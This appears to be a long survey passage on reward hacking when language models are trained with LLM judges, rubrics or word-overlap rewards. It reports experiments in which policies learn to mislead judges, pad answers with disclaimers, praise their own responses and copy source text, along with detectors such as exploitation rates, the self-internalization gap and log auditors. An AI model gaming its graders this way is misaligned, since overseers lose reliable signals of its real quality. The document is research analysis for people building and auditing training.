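Training on gpt-oss's grades raised the agreement of the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning from 41.7 to 87.8. Before this training, reasoning improved agreement for every judge except the smallest. Afterwards, the gap between judges with and without reasoning was much narrower. A developer who saw only these scores would have little reason to spend extra compute on reasoning.

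### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

Each judge that Liu and colleagues trained eventually gave high grades to the policies trained with it, often close to the maximum of 9. The differences appeared only when gpt-oss graded the same responses. In the table, "hacked" means that the training judge's grades rose while gpt-oss's grades ended low.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss | Policies as graded by gpt-oss |
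|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | hacked |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | hacked |
| 4B, reasoning, never saw gpt-oss's reasoning | 85.1 | hacked |
| 8B, reasoning, never saw gpt-oss's reasoning | 86.0 | hacked |
| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | hacked |
| 8B, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 86.0 | better, but below the long-reasoning judges |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | kept improving |
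| 8B, about 982 tokens of reasoning | 89.3 | kept improving |

The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet policies trained with the larger judge learned to exploit it, while those trained with the smaller one kept improving. Three of the reasoning judges scored about 86, within a tenth of a point of each other, but training with them led to three different outcomes.

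All four sizes of judge without reasoning led to severe hacking, though with the larger ones it generally started later and the policy reached a higher peak first. This matches what Gao and colleagues found for scalar reward models.

Rubrics didn't prevent reward hacking either. gpt-oss wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used it both when learning to grade and when grading the policy. The rubrics raised the untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but the trained judge's by only two points. But the judge still gave one overall grade, so this doesn't test a judge that grades each criterion separately.

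Another common safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and the hacking appeared with all of them.

Reasoning helped only under certain conditions. An ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned but wasn't trained on gpt-oss's grades quickly gave its policies higher grades, while their grades from gpt-oss improved little. Judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without training on gpt-oss's reasoning, did no better than judges that didn't reason. Short reasoning was also worse than long reasoning. Even a judge trained on full reasoning could be too small. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge of this kind peaked higher and then declined less than those trained with a judge of the same size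 that didn't reason, but they still declined.

The agreement test probably missed all this because its 738 examples were ordinary responses from a range of language models, similar to those the judges were trained on. Judges that agree about such responses can disagree completely about the unusual text that a policy comes to produce during training.

### What the rising grades measured

Under the reasoning judges, gpt-oss's grades rose slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000, then much faster. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy consistently used one strategy of writing text that misled the judge into giving a high grade, without doing what the user had asked. The policies probably found strategies of this kind when the grades began to rise faster.

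The judge's prompt already included a warning against such responses, because Liu and colleagues had seen some in early trials. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard v2 uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's responses with those of a fixed opponent. Its instructions and judge differ from those in the experiment, and it compares responses in pairs, which the experiment did not. The table shows the share of comparisons won, adjusted for style.

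| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

These scores put an 8-billion-parameter model level with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models in 2025. On hard prompts, which include mathematics and software engineering, a much larger model from the same Llama family won only 8.2% of the time. Learning from a small judge could not plausibly close that gap. The policy trained with the pairwise judge had learned its own version of the strategy, suited to comparisons. The two Qwen policies scored lower on this test, so the strategy is harder for some models to find.

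Policies exploited both kinds of judge. A judge without reasoning had weaknesses that gpt-oss did not share, so gpt-oss gave lower scores to the responses that exploited them. A judge that had learned gpt-oss's reasoning was a closer copy, so responses that exploited it usually scored well with gpt-oss too. The experiment shows that long reasoning makes a small judge more faithful to its teacher, gpt-oss. That is valuable if the teacher is sound, but it also means the teacher can no longer detect the exploit.

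gpt-oss was therefore a poor reference judge for its own copies. GPT-4.1 had supplied neither the grades nor the reasoning that the small judges learned from, though it comes from the same company as gpt-oss and may have similar weaknesses. Success with two judges is still more evidence than many papers offer, and here it was wrong. Reading a hundred responses revealed what neither judge had.

Some gains under a reference judge may still be real, such as the slow ones before step 700. The main example that Liu and colleagues analyse comes later, from step 1,100. They didn't have people compare the earlier responses with the starting model's, so we don't know how much training with the reasoning judges improved the policies before they learned to mislead the judges.

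### An accurate reward can teach slowly

A judge can also fail by teaching the policy almost nothing. Suppose one judge grades four of the policy's apologies 8.00, 8.01, 8.02 and 8.03, in the right order. Another grades them 3, 5, 7 and 9, but occasionally gets two the wrong way round. The first judge is more accurate, because accuracy measures only how often the better response gets the higher grade. But its grades are so close together that the policy gets barely more reward for the best apology than for the worst.

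Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this idea into a theorem. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to one instruction. If y and y′ are two responses that the policy writes independently, it equals

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

so it is large when typical responses get clearly different rewards. They then prove that, in ordinary policy-gradient training (the family of methods to which GRPO belongs), the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

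$$V^{-1/3}$$

with V averaged over the training instructions. The first judge's grades have a variance of 0.000125 and the second's have a variance of 5, which is 40,000 times as large. The minimum training time is therefore about 34 times as long with the first judge.

The proof starts from the fact that a low variance makes the gradient small. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the policy. Razin and colleagues show that a low variance also limits how fast the gradient changes, so a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly. This limits how fast training can improve the true quality of the responses, as well as the reward.

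Two more theorems follow from this. First, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives one good response a much higher reward than the others. Second, the best reward model depends on the policy, because a reward model that separates one policy's responses may give nearly equal rewards to all of a second policy's responses. The proofs of these two theorems use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible response, and all three theorems assume exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a real language model.

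Razin and colleagues therefore tested the ideas on real models. In place of human judges, they used ArmoRM, the 8-billion-parameter reward model that was also compared with RLCF. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows some of the six, with all rewards on a common scale.

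| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

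The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Its true quality, as scored by ArmoRM, rose much more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect copy of ArmoRM raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. The advantage didn't last, because quality levels off sooner with an imperfect reward and can then fall because of reward hacking.

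After one pass, the gain in quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the 2-billion-parameter RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most on its own reward, but their true quality didn't rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate. Low variance also can't explain the hacked policies in the Meta and Yale experiment. Grades from the judge with the shortest reasoning rose faster during training than grades from the judge with medium reasoning, so the policy was quickly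 learning the wrong behavior.

### Does GRPO remove the problem?

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so grades of 8.00, 8.01, 8.02 and 8.03 and grades of 3, 5, 7 and 9 both become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the tiny differences are reliable, the division removes the disadvantage of having grades so close together. Razin and colleagues include GRPO among the methods their conclusions cover and ran some experiments with it, but their proof is for training without this division.

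The trouble is that a real judge's tiny differences are often noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes each reward as

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where f is the response's true quality and ε is the judge's error. Suppose one apology is truly 0.1 points better than another, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, the worse apology gets the higher grade about 44% of the time. GRPO then stretches the difference to full size, whichever way round it is. With errors of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the order would almost never be wrong and the same stretching would be useful.

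*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives that, with the division, the smallest possible average squared error in GRPO's estimate of the right update is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the variance doubles that minimum. Sampling more responses per instruction reduces the error, but the judge has to grade them all.

In experiments, the effect of removing the division depends on the reward. In the 2025 paper, removing it while training on scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model made the policy's responses both better (on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard) and more varied. Removing it made little difference when the reward was a simple, noise-free check. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge and Liang, 2026) proves that the division can speed up training, because it adjusts the size of each update to the instruction. In that paper's mathematics experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, however,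 the division made no statistically significant difference.

GRPO makes the scale of the grades unimportant, but the judge still has to separate the policy's responses by more than its random error. Multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't help, because it enlarges the errors too. Razin and colleagues found in early trials that it didn't change their results. Liu and colleagues used the judge's expected score as the reward, which at least breaks some ties.

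### What benchmark scores predict

Public benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, and whether accuracy matters depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on RewardBench 2, then used each to pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores picked better responses, with a correlation of 0.87. This matches the theory, because picking the best response depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, not on the size of the gaps between their scores.

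The link was much weaker for training. Malik and colleagues used PPO with 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but all those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good ones, provided they suited the policy. These policies scored about as well as a model trained with DPO on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3.

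Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different starting model from the policy's, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark. They also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the method behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model, instead of downloading the reward model.

An older benchmark, the first RewardBench, predicted training results even less well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on it tended to train worse policies. A single ranking also can't account for what a developer wants from the policy. For example, an earlier Skywork reward model beat RLCF's checklists on general tests but lost to them on tests of stated requirements. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) covers only instruction-following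 and asks judges to rank several responses to each instruction. It reports that its scores correlate more strongly with later performance than those of existing benchmarks.

*RLLM* gives the clearest evidence on which responses a judge should be tested on. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems with different judges, none of which saw the correct answers. The final tests have known answers, so a judge's mistakes can't inflate the measured gains. The accuracy column shows how often the judge correctly identified the policy's own solutions as right or wrong. Guessing would score about 50%.

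| Judge | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Policy's average in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, scalar | – | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 56.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the policy's responses | 56.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 70.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama's responses | – | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's responses | – | 40.4% |
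| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's responses | 81.1% | 43.4% |

The Skywork model scored highest on RewardBench 2, but training with it improved the policy less than training with a prompted judge a fifth of its size. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the smaller judge could generate reasoning about the mathematics, which a scalar model can't do.

The last four rows compare the same 32-billion-parameter judge with different training. Each trained version became more accurate on the kind of response it was trained on, but only training on the policy's own responses improved the policy. Training the judge on another model's responses produced a slightly worse policy than the untrained judge did. Even the successful version, which was 11 points more accurate, improved the policy's mathematics score by only 1.5 points. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that one cause may be groups in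 which the policy's attempts are all correct or all incorrect.

To make the test useful, a developer should therefore have people grade responses from the policy itself, then check both the judge's ranking and the gap between its scores for good and bad responses. The developer should also repeat the test during training, because the judges in the Meta and Yale experiment would probably have passed at step 0, before the exploits appeared.

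### What this leaves open for very small judges

TinyJudge's policies improved, although the results from Meta and Yale suggest that they shouldn't have. TinyJudge's specialists have 0.6 billion parameters and don't reason, and the smallest judges in the Meta and Yale experiment were hacked despite being almost three times as large. Three of TinyJudge's five tests check the responses with code, so a policy couldn't have scored well on those by misleading a judge. The two experiments differ in several ways, so it is unclear why their results differ.

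| | TinyJudge | Meta and Yale |
|---|---|---|
| Question put to the judge | Does the response meet this constraint? | How good is the response, from 0 to 9? |
| Reward from code | half | none |
| Training steps | 400 | up to 1,200 |
| Responses graded | 409,600 | 1.2 million or 9.8 million |

TinyJudge's whole run graded about as many responses as the first 400 steps of Liu and colleagues' run if their batch size of 1,024 counts responses, or the first 50 steps if it counts instructions. Either way, it ended well before the scores of their policies began to rise rapidly through misleading the judge. TinyJudge's specialists may be robust, or the run may have been too short to expose their weaknesses.

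The narrow questions may also have helped. A judge that gives an overall grade has to weigh everything in the response, including text that is there only to influence the grade. A judge that grades only style has less to consider, and the code still withholds half of the reward if the response ignores the hard constraints. But a narrow judge has learned from a narrow set of examples, so unusual text could more easily cause it to make mistakes.

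*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a judge of individual rubric criteria. The verdicts came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, so the model didn't have to write an answer. As a reward, the probe trained a better policy than an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts, and it took far less time to judge. However, the probe was trained on science data, and the paper warns that it may need further calibration for dialogue and long-form instruction-following.

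Whitehouse and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 ordinary chat requests, using an untrained copy of the model to compare responses in pairs. The policy's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, slightly above the 43.0% it reached with the Skywork reward model. This judge did reason, and GPT-4o did the final grading. A gain of this size is much less suspicious than an 8-billion-parameter model matching o3, but the evidence is of the same kind.

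To separate the explanations, someone would have to train two policies, one against narrow specialists and the other against an overall grade from a judge of the same size. Both runs would need the same share of code and well over 1,000 steps. People would also have to read samples from throughout training. A developer can't replace these readers with another judge, but the reading takes fairly little time. At two minutes per response, reading 100 responses from each of 12 points in a run would take 40 hours.

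## How do models exploit cheap and expensive judges?

A rubric splits one overall grade into many narrow questions, which should leave a policy less room to mislead its judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that judges pass criteria that a response doesn't meet, and that a response can meet more of the criteria while getting worse overall. A more expensive judge greatly reduced the grading errors but didn't stop responses from getting worse while meeting more criteria.

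### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions in some runs and about 19,800 science questions in others. As in Rubrics as Rewards, each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run and was the teacher in the Meta and Yale experiment.

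The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel graded the same responses with the same rubrics but never supplied a reward.

Before training the policy, the researchers compared several candidate judges' verdicts on its responses with the panel's majority verdicts. The table gives each judge's errors as a percentage of all its verdicts. A false negative is a criterion that the judge wrongly marks as unmet.

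| Judge | Medicine, false positives | Medicine, false negatives | Science, false positives | Science, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

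The untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria, so GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed roughly one in seven of the unmet ones. A judge's size did not reliably predict its accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B was nearly as accurate as a model six times as large, while Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed about a third of all criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train policies with GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, so we don't know how well either would resist exploitation.

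The panel makes mistakes too. Medical and science experts had labelled about 3,200 criteria in each subject, and the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1 against those labels. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and 75. Because the strong judge agreed with experts about as well as the panel did, some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine frontier judges overlap so much that the nine are worth about two independent votes, so agreement among three judges is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

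### The exploitation rate

To separate real improvement from the judge's mistakes, the researchers tested the policy on 300 new questions every 25 steps and looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge had failed at the previous test and now passed. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

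The sums run over every criterion of every test question. The weight of a criterion is w. N_t is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion at step t and 0 otherwise, and J_t is 1 if every panel member rejects it and 0 otherwise. For example, if the judge newly passes four apologies for warmth, with equal weights, and every panel member rejects one of them as cold, the rate is 0.25. The measure is conservative because it doesn't count a criterion as exploited if only two panel members reject it.

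With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

A rate of 65% covers only the most recent credits, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the reward was false. The rate can also rise without any increase in wrong credits, once the policy has made the easy, real improvements. The panel's scores are a better measure of the damage. In medicine, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then slipped to 36.0% by step 450. In science, it rose from 30.2% to 35.7% and ended at 35.3%. Training with the weak judge improved the policy for a while, but the judge's grades kept rising after the improvement stopped.

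HealthBench, with its physician-written criteria, gives the same picture for the two medical runs. GPT-4.1 did the grading.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

After step 200, the policy trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a quarter, but their scores give 19%.) Stopping that run at step 200 would have achieved three quarters of the best gain from the strong judge. But a developer would have had difficulty knowing when to stop, because the decline did not show up in GPT-4o-mini's own grades.

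The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Each setup had only one run, which is a weakness because results can vary between runs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed. Still, the rise appeared in two subjects and at three policy sizes, so its direction is probably right even if the exact figures aren't. The accuracy a judge needs is less clear. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training against judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than when it started. But GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on only 76% of science criteria, and the policy trained against it still finished above its starting point.

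As with code checks, the kind of leniency matters as well as the amount. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task whose true reward could be calculated exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a panel. Training on the true reward raised the policy's score from 73.1% to 87.1%. With one lenient checker, the checker's score reached 94.0% while the true score fell to 66.7%. A second checker looked only for the right final decision, which every response contained, and gave nearly all of them full marks. Because this leniency benefited nearly every response equally, the policy had little to exploit. It learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps, and its true score fell only to 71.4%.

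### Three kinds of wrong pass

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four main runs in which the training judge newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence explaining each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the cases into three kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Apology that wrongly passes |
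|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Apologizes for the late parcel and explains the delay | It apologizes but explains nothing |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Tells the customer to keep the damaged item | It promises a replacement and doesn't mention the damaged one |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | Gives the date on which the refund will arrive | It remarks that refunds usually take a few days |

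GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models. Those proportions also barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the three kinds reflect a basic difficulty in grading against rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. That may be right, but a single model sorted all the cases, and its biases could have made the proportions look more alike than they were.

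A model can benefit from a judge's mistakes simply by touching briefly on many topics. This gives the judge more chances to accept half an answer, infer a missing statement or accept a related statement in place of the required one.

The judge graded all of a response's criteria in one call, but this does not appear to explain its errors. When the researchers used separate calls for the medical criteria that experts had labelled, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. In the TinyJudge pilot, separate calls had raised precision by two to nine points, so their benefit evidently varies with the judge and the criteria.

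### When the rubric is the problem

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can only apply the criteria it is given. To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

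The panel members also rated each response from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training nearly tripled the length of the responses, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, such as facts, warnings and formatting, and only 8.6% was on errors and other things it should avoid. After training, the policy satisfied 42.5% of the first group, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer.

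This imbalance is hard to avoid when writing a rubric. The shop can list everything its apology should mention, but not every way an apology could be rambling, misleading or irritating. A policy trained on such a list will tend to write long letters.

The drop in factual correctness seems to come mostly from the extra length. Responses that met more of the criteria about what to include contained more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. These are only correlations, and nobody in this experiment trained a policy on a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away.

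The comparison without the rubric was also not quite neutral, because its prompt told the judges to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That instruction would make the judges more likely to prefer the untrained model. But it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the responses had tripled in length and conciseness had fallen by almost three points out of seven. On HealthBench questions, where the trained policy wrote less, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

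A better judge still helps. In the four main runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar loss in medical consultations. Rubric training raised a coverage score by five points but lowered an appropriateness score by 28, to less than half its starting value. Two judges that compared responses without a rubric preferred the model without rubric training 65.7% and 93.6% of the time. But both judges preferred the rubric-trained model in dialogue and writing, and they disagreed in science. A customer apology is closer to dialogue than to medicine, so rubric training may suit it better than the medical results suggest, unless the judges simply prefer longer responses.

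### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three frontier models at every checkpoint, which is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They found one, which they call the self-internalization gap, in the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own text.

1. At each checkpoint, the policy receives a question together with its rubric, and writes ten responses that try to follow the rubric.
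2. The researchers compute the average log-probability per token of each response as the policy wrote it, with the rubric in view. Call this ℓ_with.
3. They compute the same quantity with the rubric removed from the prompt, ℓ_without.
4. The gap is the average difference over 300 questions:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

The gap is normally negative, because the policy is less likely to write such a response without the rubric. If the averages for an apology are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. If they are −0.6 and −0.5 later in training, the gap has narrowed to −0.1, because the policy has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

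In all four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, while GPT-4o-mini's own score peaked at or near the end of each run. Presumably the policy had begun to write text that earned high scores from this judge but didn't resemble what a model actually following the rubric would write.

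In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, while stopping where GPT-4o-mini's score was highest lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The improvement is small, but the test is cheap compared with a panel.

The method works only if the policy can already follow a rubric in its prompt. With the medical rubrics in its prompt, the untrained model scored 75% with the panel, about twice the highest score that training with GPT-4o-mini achieved without them. The model already had most of the necessary ability, so training mainly had to teach it which criteria to expect.

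But a developer can't use the gap to detect a bad rubric. A policy that has learned a rubric full of things to include will close the gap by writing longer and longer answers. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing this way while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary run, nobody knows in advance which flaws the judge has or when the policy will find them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a flaw of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward from two judges:

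$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

The first judge grades the response against its rubric as usual. The second checks for one planted feature and sets b to 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The four planted features were certain words, a certain format, good wishes to the reader, and the model's praise of its own answer. The bonus α was 0.5 in the main experiments. Qwen3-4B was the policy, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The researchers tested each feature on the VerInstruct instructions and on HealthBench, for a total of eight runs.

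They dated the start of the hacking to the step at which the biased reward had risen clearly above the clean one and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring responses. By this test, the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It never learned to exploit good wishes on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, perhaps because its responses there almost never contained these features by chance.

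Wang and colleagues suspected that a policy finds a bias sooner if the planted feature already tends to appear in good responses. They measured this tendency with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. For example, if 20% of successful responses contain a favoured word, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If 10% of unsuccessful ones contain it, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25.

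These are the VerInstruct runs in which hacking occurred. The untrained model scored 31.7% on IFBench.

| Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | IFBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.3% |
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3% |
| A certain format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3% |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7% |

The order fits the explanation that ordinary learning reinforces a feature that accompanies good responses, and the policy then has many chances to receive the bonus for it. But six hacked runs are too few to establish a rule. The table also shows that short trials can miss hacking. A developer who tested the self-praising setup for 400 steps would have seen nothing wrong, yet that setup eventually did the most harm.

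Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, use of the planted feature rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps. The exception was the run with the format bias. Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

Most of this exploitation would not have shown up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5%, compared with 10.3% for the untrained model and 8.5% for the cleanly trained policy. The LLM that compares responses on Arena-Hard may favor some of the same features as the biased judge.

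Models can also learn to praise their own responses when nobody has deliberately rewarded it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy in ordinary rubric training that increasingly claimed to have met the rubric, even when it left out the required explanation. The judge could still give such responses high scores. Habits like this can spread beyond the training questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that a policy carries an exploit over to new questions when the exploit is a way of writing, but not when it depends on one particular answer. Replacing the judge with a jury didn't remove a doubt that all the jurors shared.

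CHERRL also let Wang and colleagues test an automated auditor, because they knew when the hacking had started. The auditor is an LLM agent that reads the training log, which lists each step, instruction, response and score. It has no access to the judges, but it can search the log, run calculations and compare early responses with late ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the auditor flagged all six hacked runs.

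This test was fairly easy because each run had a single bias, and its bonus was as much as half of the clean reward's range. A real judge's biases are weaker and mixed together, so they would be harder to see in a log.

### Rewards that count words

Some developers train without a judge, rewarding easily computed signs of quality such as word overlap between two texts. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied this in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system finds relevant documents and a language model answers from them. Developers often evaluate such systems with judges that check whether the documents support the response, without a correct answer to compare it with. Nagori trained policies on simple word-based proxies for the qualities these judges score.

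The policies learned to copy text from documents. Copied text overlaps perfectly with its source, and a judge of faithfulness will also rate it highly, whether or not it answers the question. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, accuracy fell from 0.51 before training to an average of 0.21 afterward. Nagori counted only answers that the policy stated itself, so a response made up of copied text received no credit. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74).

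Accuracy fell when policies copied text instead of answering. Policies that answered first and copied afterwards stayed accurate, though their responses became cluttered. The reward also encouraged policies to repeat the question, which didn't reduce accuracy either.

A common countermeasure, penalizing bad formatting, backfired. Nagori tested the penalty and a cleaning step, separately and together, with six random seeds. The copy rate was 0.27 with cleaning alone, and the penalty raised it to 0.99.

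A more sophisticated checker doesn't necessarily prevent copying. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), the reward was the share of a response's sentences that a checker found to be supported by the source documents. Write s_a for the share of the policy's own sentences that are supported, s_c for the share of copied ones, and ρ for the proportion of the response that is copied. The reward is then

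$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

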